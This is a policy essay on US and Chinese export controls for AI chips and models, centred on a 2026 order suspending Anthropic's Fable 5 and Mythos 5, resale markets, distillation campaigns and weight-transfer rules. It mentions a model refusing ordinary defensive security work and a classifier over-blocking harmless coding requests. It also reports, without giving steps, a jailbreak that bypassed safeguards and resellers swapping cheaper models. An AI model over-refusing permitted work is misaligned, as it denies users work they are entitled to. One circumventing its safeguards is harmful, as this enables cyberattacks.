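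The controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. If Chinese chips become good enough, American export licenses will matter much less, however well the United States enforces them. Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives would then no longer be met.

On the current evidence, the controls seem to be slowing China down, at a considerable cost in enforcement and lost sales. A more precise assessment is difficult because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, leakage is 13% if China would otherwise have bought another 5 million, but 66% if it would have bought only another million.

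The controls would still have some effect even at 66% leakage, because the benefit of smuggling grows with the number of chips. Someone who smuggles 1,000 chips into China has to take the same risks again to supply the next 1,000, whereas a model's weights need to be stolen only once.

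## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models made by Anthropic, an American company. This was the first time the United States had used these controls on a model rather than on the chips that train one, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Customers used both models over the internet, on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company could cut everyone off within hours, which no chip exporter can do.

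### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

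The government then learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter forbidding access to either model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

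| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Export order | None | None |
| June 26 | Second letter from Commerce | None | Approved US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the order | None until the next day | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Users worldwide | Approved organizations, with more under discussion |

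In the second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. An annex listed the partners, and Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

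Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because it had few enough customers for Commerce to approve them by name. This is channel control in its simplest form. Fable 5 had too many users for that, so its return depended on satisfying the government about the product itself.

### Treating remote use as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China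 and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Neither power settles whether someone who types a question into a hosted model has received an export. As with rented chips, the bureau's published position was that they had not, unless the provider handed over technology or source code. It took this position in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry had relied on for years and which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that the bureau did not already have that power.

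The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law reaches them through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 doesn't fit this definition, because the user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Deemed exports exclude even object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

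Commerce could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can distill the model, so access is a slow form of release. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and the risk Lutnick named was use by foreign spies, not copying. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would avoid the problem of release, but the letter named the two models, not particular answers.

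The military-intelligence provision was a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns certain users in certain countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave public grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says a license requirement this broad has no precedent.

Another possible defense for Anthropic was the exemption for published software, which Commerce had to narrow to keep control of gun files. The Harvard essay calls this defense plausible, but it looks weaker than the argument about release, because it is hard to claim both that users never receive the model and that the company has published it.

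Four House members, two from each party, raised some of these problems in a letter to Lutnick on June 18. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asked whether Commerce had met the legal requirements for consultation and public notice on emerging technology controls. It also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order, and whether other models still on the market had the same abilities.

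Legion, a litigation technology startup and Anthropic customer, sued the government over the order on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, but it employed developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

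Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the court never ruled on whether remote use is an export. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order's early withdrawal was good for users, but it left the government free to make the same legal argument again.

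### "Recklessness" or a misunderstanding

The administration blamed Anthropic's behavior as much as its model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. Several of the outlet's sources said officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Administration officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that, according to another official, the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that request failed.

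Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Officials did not explain their concern in the letter either. On June 12 the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

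The two sides also disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

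Anthropic ran these tests to defend itself, so they deserve some caution. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in the Amazon report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. If that is right, the order failed Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives, because a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 could do the same tasks with a Chinese model.

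The better argument for the order is that other bypasses might follow the first. CyberScoop reports that the Amazon findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were coming soon, and a successful one would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, but says testers spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch without success. The government took part in the testing and let the release go ahead on June 9. On that evidence, the danger was real but not obviously more urgent on June 12 than it had been three days earlier.

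### A new safeguard ends the order

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a classifier blocks something, Fable 5 notifies the user, and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

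Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The company's account is awkward for Commerce because it implies that the safeguards were already very good when the department ordered the models off the market. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

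Commerce said it withdrew the order because it had reassessed the "diversion risks" of the two models. But when Fable 5 went back to users around the world, Anthropic had changed the product and had not announced any new check on who those users were. The department had started with an order about customers and ended up doing something close to post-market inspection, in which it investigated a reported fault, tested a correction and let the product back on sale.

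The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. It is encouraging that Anthropic could block a known bypass within weeks, but a classifier trained against one technique may do worse against another that nobody has reported.

The correction also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably innocent, to make disguised attacks less likely to get through, and it had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Before the order, some security professionals had complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work.

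Even a small error rate can affect many lawful users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers send a million coding requests and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 for every harmful one it catches. Anthropic has not said what the real proportion is. This does less damage than an outright refusal because Opus 4.8 can do many of the same jobs, but customers who pay for the best model will notice the difference.

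Anthropic also wants a common scale for judging jailbreaks, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that led to the order would presumably score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right. A scale written by the companies may be too lenient. Still, the two sides had no agreed measure in June, whereas a safety agency that finds a loose part in a toy normally has a standard for deciding whether to recall it.

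### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the order that officials wanted to test. He had canceled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. His adviser David Sacks then secured a shorter review period and kept the scheme voluntary.

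Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the procedure in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies first develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. Just Security points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long this stage can last.

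Under one clause, nothing in that part of the executive order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce told Anthropic that the company needed a license. The two are technically compatible, because the clause limits only what the executive order authorizes and Commerce relied on export law. That distinction would give little reassurance to a company planning its next release.

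On June 26, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, about 12 days later.

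Officials finished a framework for carrying out the executive order by its deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at an August 4 White House meeting, which also included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from journalists. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Officials from several offices would take part. The framework applies only to closed models. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials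 said they were considering whether to add open-weight ones.

Critics from different political camps call this a de facto licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the Trump team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, on the left, thinks the June order is an implicit threat to every company that builds a frontier model. He worries that a president could use the system to favor friends, for instance by naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's.

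The executive order is voluntary as written. Levi and colleagues found no penalty in it for a company that declines to take part, though they thought such a company might lose government contracts or early access to other firms' models. But by the administration's own account, Anthropic received the export order after turning down a request to pause. After the dispute, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and giving approval is the role of a licensing authority. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of June and July. The August framework is harder to judge until a company turns down a review and the public finds out what happens next.

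A formal license might suit the companies better. The FDA has to tell a drug maker what evidence it wants, and the maker can challenge a refusal. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that month endorsing FDA-style testing before release.

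The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Congress may now press for answers. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told clients to expect more oversight from the new Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Members have also introduced related bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

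### Speed, reversibility and cost

The order stopped a product faster than almost any recall could. Commerce acted three days after the release, and customers lost access that evening. The State Department acted just as quickly against the Liberator gun files in 2013, but many people had already downloaded them. Fable 5's users had downloaded nothing that would run without Anthropic, although they kept the answers they had already received.

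Enforcement also took little effort. Commerce had to deal with only one company, rather than thousands of gun dealers or a chain of chip distributors, and it began with a single letter. Leakage from the service was presumably close to zero while the models were off, but this may not have prevented any harm if weaker models could do the same work.

The government could also reverse the order if it was a mistake. Turning a hosted model back on takes about a day, but getting permission took much longer. The 18 days offline would be about 5% of Fable 5's useful life if Anthropic replaces it after a year. Officials may also act on weaker evidence when they believe they can easily reverse a decision.

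Almost everyone the order harmed had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. American users lost access only because the company couldn't distinguish them from foreigners, so a working identity check would have let them keep it. The order also covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and an identity check would not have helped them. Those defenders lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers using other models were unaffected. Nationality is also a crude guide to misuse, since an American criminal would have passed the check.

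Commerce could have acted more narrowly. It could have asked for the new classifier first, or restricted only users in the countries its legal provision covers, though Anthropic would still have needed a way to identify them. It could also have allowed more time, as it did for data centers when it restricted rented chips that November.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off foreign access to America's best models undercut its own program to promote AI exports (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but criticized the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the episode.

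Foreign competitors noticed the order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and promoted it as free of borders. A leading Japanese laboratory advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence, which is plausible for the advertising but less so for the models, because they take much longer than a day to train. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, so the order can't explain it, but it does mean that customers who wanted to switch had alternatives.

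## Identity checks and the resale of blocked AI services

Anthropic was refusing customers because of where they came from well before the export order of June 2026. It does not sell access to Claude, its family of AI models, in China. Anthropic writes this rule itself, decides who it covers and closes the accounts of people who break it. Even so, Chinese companies and individuals used Claude heavily in 2026, largely through resellers.

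The ban originally depended on where a customer was, and some Chinese companies got around it through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore excluded any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude's answers to train competing models.

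Anthropic was the first major American AI company to publicly block customers because of foreign ownership, according to TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions. Like opioid distributors and chip sellers, Anthropic had a financial reason to keep supplying doubtful customers. But it also had a commercial reason to refuse, since a customer who copies its models can become a competitor. Its private incentive to prevent copying, at least, is therefore stronger than the weak incentives that worried Kraakman.

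### Why Anthropic checks only some customers

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. It said this applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the request may appear when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of a routine integrity check. An organization may also have to give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

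Because the checks were selective, Anthropic still could not confirm the nationality of its users when the export order arrived in June.

Checking everyone's identity would be expensive and would put off honest customers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that April, said that AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

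Identity checks are much less of a burden for a company that sells computing power in bulk. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that proposals for identity checks in AI began with cloud companies, whose customers for training large models are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs. A company that sells answers from a finished model receives an enormous number of small requests, many generated by software.

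How thoroughly a company can investigate its customers depends partly on how much each one spends. Suppose a cloud company has 100 customers who each buy $50 million worth of computing a year. Spending $20,000 to investigate each one, enough to trace the owners and telephone the directors, would cost $2 million, or 0.04% of its sales. Now suppose an AI provider has a million customers who each pay $20 a month. The same investigation would cost $20 billion, against annual sales of $240 million. With a budget of $2 million, the provider could spend $2 on each customer, which might pay for comparing a face with a passport but not for finding out who the person works for.

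API customers are harder to check than companies that train models on rented computers, partly because there are more of them. A company training a model stays for months, so one investigation remains useful for a long time, whereas a banned API customer may be back the same day under another name. Many API customers are also businesses that pass on requests from their own users, and the provider has to trust these businesses to know who those users are. Closer monitoring would help, but Ansari notes that watching individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than watching training runs does.

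Selective identity checks are a reasonable approach. Anthropic can ask for identification only from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, much as ATF uses crime-gun traces to decide which dealers to inspect. This works only if the accounts involved show signs that Anthropic can detect.

### Millions of exchanges with Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

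Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses, technical details of requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It said other companies had in some cases seen the same activity on their services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the technical details matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching the MiniMax campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

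Anthropic's account is detailed, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and lobbies for export controls. The account describes the kinds of evidence Anthropic had but doesn't include the data an outsider would need to check that evidence.

The figures grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Lawfare gives the dates as April 22 to June 5. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them:

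| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter and about 1.6 million a day from May to July. Either the campaign sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

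It is also unclear how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But the number of exchanges does not show how many of the answers were useful, or how good the models would have been without them.

### Replies from China and action in Washington

None of the first three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that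 distillation is common across the industry. He is right that it is common, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate, but Anthropic objects that these companies used fake accounts and had no permission.

China's commerce ministry has rejected the accusations more directly, saying that American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

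The White House made those claims in a memo of April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, as PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*) and promised that the government would work with AI companies to identify the activity.

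A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further than the memo. Their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, said that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to MeriTalk.

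### Claude at a tenth of the price

The laboratories are only some of the customers in a much larger resale market. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) describes professors, students, software engineers and hobbyists who buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller forwards the customer's request to Claude and returns the answer. The business is technically illegal in China too, but Qian says the government shows little interest in stopping it.

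Qian found unauthorized access on sale for as little as 10% of the official price. Sellers usually charged one yuan, about a seventh of the official price, for a dollar's worth of tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge). Smuggled chips, by contrast, cost more than lawful ones.

Resellers can charge so little partly because they get some of their access for much less than Anthropic charges, including by fraud. They can also make money by supplying a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered, and by keeping the conversations and selling them as training data. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from the conversations. Qian could not confirm how common this was, but Anthropic's September report says that SenseTime trained on conversations bought from outside vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own resale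 service, apparently to collect customers' exchanges.

A customer who pays a tenth of the price may therefore also be paying in privacy and quality.

### Which model the buyer gets

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested whether resellers supply the models they advertise. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the resellers. The researchers tested three of the 17 in depth by sending the same questions to each reseller and to the official service.

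In the most striking result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on questions from the American medical licensing exam through Google's own service, while what the resellers sold under that name scored about 37%. Scores on a legal test were also more than 40 percentage points lower through the resellers.

The researchers used fingerprinting to identify which model was answering. They sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, for example, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download.

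But Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. Qian cites the medical result as evidence that resellers swap models, but the study doesn't establish that. The three resellers also matched the official answers at almost exactly the same rate, just under 50%, so a shared supplier or a shared change of settings is at least as plausible as three separate frauds.

Four of the 11 failures matched a newer or larger model from the same company, which a reseller trying to save money would have no obvious reason to supply. A few may be errors in the test. The evidence of cheating is stronger where the match was to a much cheaper model.

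An ordinary customer would struggle to notice a swap. One reseller's version of GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. The genuine GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.61% and 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, too close for a buyer to tell them apart. The difference showed only on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

*KBF* (2026) tries to make it cheaper to detect when a reseller has substituted a different model. Its method asks obscure questions near the limit of what a model knows, where different models tend to give different answers. This amounts to post-market inspection by the buyer. Like any single test, it can't stop a reseller from switching models soon after passing, and customers have nobody who can order a remedy. Four of the 17 resellers in the CISPA study had closed by the time the researchers wrote it up.

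### Whose request the provider sees

Resale also hides the customer from Anthropic. A provider whose service is resold is a chaperone, in Kraakman's sense, only to the reseller, and its record of the reseller's account mixes requests from people it doesn't know.

Anthropic's September report describes an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a foreign state. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them wrote the application in about an hour. The proposed research aimed to weaken the virus, and Claude's safeguards did not block the request, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic would have needed to know who the customer was to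 judge which use was more likely.

When access is resold, the provider can still read each request, so a classifier can block a dangerous question whoever sends it. But resale makes it harder for the provider to connect one person's questions over time, or to notice when somebody has split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts.

The relaying sometimes gave Anthropic information it would not otherwise have had. Its report says that Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person.

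### Do the checks help?

Judged by price alone, identity checks seem to have failed, since Chinese customers can buy what is advertised as Claude for much less than Americans pay. Qian argues that each new check creates a market for ways around it. Providers then can no longer tell who is really using their services, and when they close an account, a replacement can appear within hours.

The economics support part of this argument. Suppose a new check adds $100 to the cost of every fraudulent account. For the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, that would total $2.4 million, or 15 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. A large laboratory could probably afford this, and a reseller could spread the cost over many customers. A student who wanted one account would have to pay the full $100, and would do better to buy access from the reseller. So a stricter check can push the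 least dangerous users into the resale market, where their ordinary requests help hide the laboratories' traffic. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of traffic.

The main argument for identity checks is that they create records that make it possible to hold someone responsible. A government can sanction Alibaba or MiniMax only if it knows what they did. Anthropic did trace accounts to individual researchers, but it did so by monitoring traffic, and it published those findings in February, two months before it introduced photo checks. The September report does not give the number of resellers that the photo checks caught.

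Closing accounts did not stop Alibaba for long either. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Dropping the regional ban would not obviously be better. Ordinary Chinese developers could then sign up under their own names, which would leave the laboratories fewer people to hide among. But the laboratories could also sign up through their employees, whom a $2 identity check would not distinguish from anyone else. Anthropic would also have to accept the security risks that led it to exclude Chinese companies.

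Identity checks seem most worthwhile for a few especially dangerous capabilities, where the provider can investigate each customer properly. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology capabilities, which it thinks it can safely offer only to trusted users. It also reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

For models on general sale, safeguards in the product may be more effective than checks on the customer. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they had judged to be less well protected.

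## Rules on transferring and publishing model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without an account with its developer and without the kind of safeguards that made Zhipu give up on copying Fable 5. Two governments have therefore tried to require licenses for moving weights. The United States wrote a rule in January 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. China proposed its own in October 2026. Both focused on private transfers and did little about publication, which is the only step nobody can undo.

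### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach the threshold.

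A developer would have needed a license to send these weights to anyone abroad. Officials would have considered the destination, how powerful the model was, and what security the recipient promised. An exception covered companies based and headquartered in 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

The bureau concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, or competitors work them out, but producing the weights takes an enormous amount of computing. The bureau also thought that every copy stored abroad gave thieves another target, even in an allied country with good export controls. Unlike chips, which smugglers have to carry across a border, stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

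One aim of the rule was to have the newest weights spread in stages, so that officials and developers had time to learn what each generation of models could do, and to work on safeguards, before copies were widespread. The rule placed no new limits on apps and APIs, so foreign customers could keep using the models through them in the meantime.

The rule exempted open-weight models, those whose developers publish the weights. The bureau called this consistent with its general practice. Export controls normally do not cover published material, so Commerce had to write a special exception to control gun files. The exemption is also practical because an export license names a recipient, a destination and a use, which a developer cannot specify for a public download. An official could decide only whether the developer may publish at all.

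Under the exemption, an American developer would have needed permission to send one copy of its weights to a laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world, including the Chinese military. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source AI outside the controls. It did, but the rule would still have been useful, because a company that has spent a fortune on training is unlikely to give the result to all its competitors just to avoid applying for a license. The license requirement would have covered the most capable models for as long as closed models stayed ahead of open ones. That lead may not last, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open models as rapidly closing the gap.

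Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the bureau, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies. Many were presumably about chips, because the same rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still mattered.

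The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the license requirement for exporting model weights on November 19, 2026, and abolished the export category for weights. The same rule restricted rented computing power. The Commerce Department can still single out one developer by confidential letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The repeal is poor evidence on whether licensing weights works, because nobody ever had to apply for a license. There are no figures for leakage, refusals or the cost of reviewing applications.

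### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until November 15 to comment. The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers.

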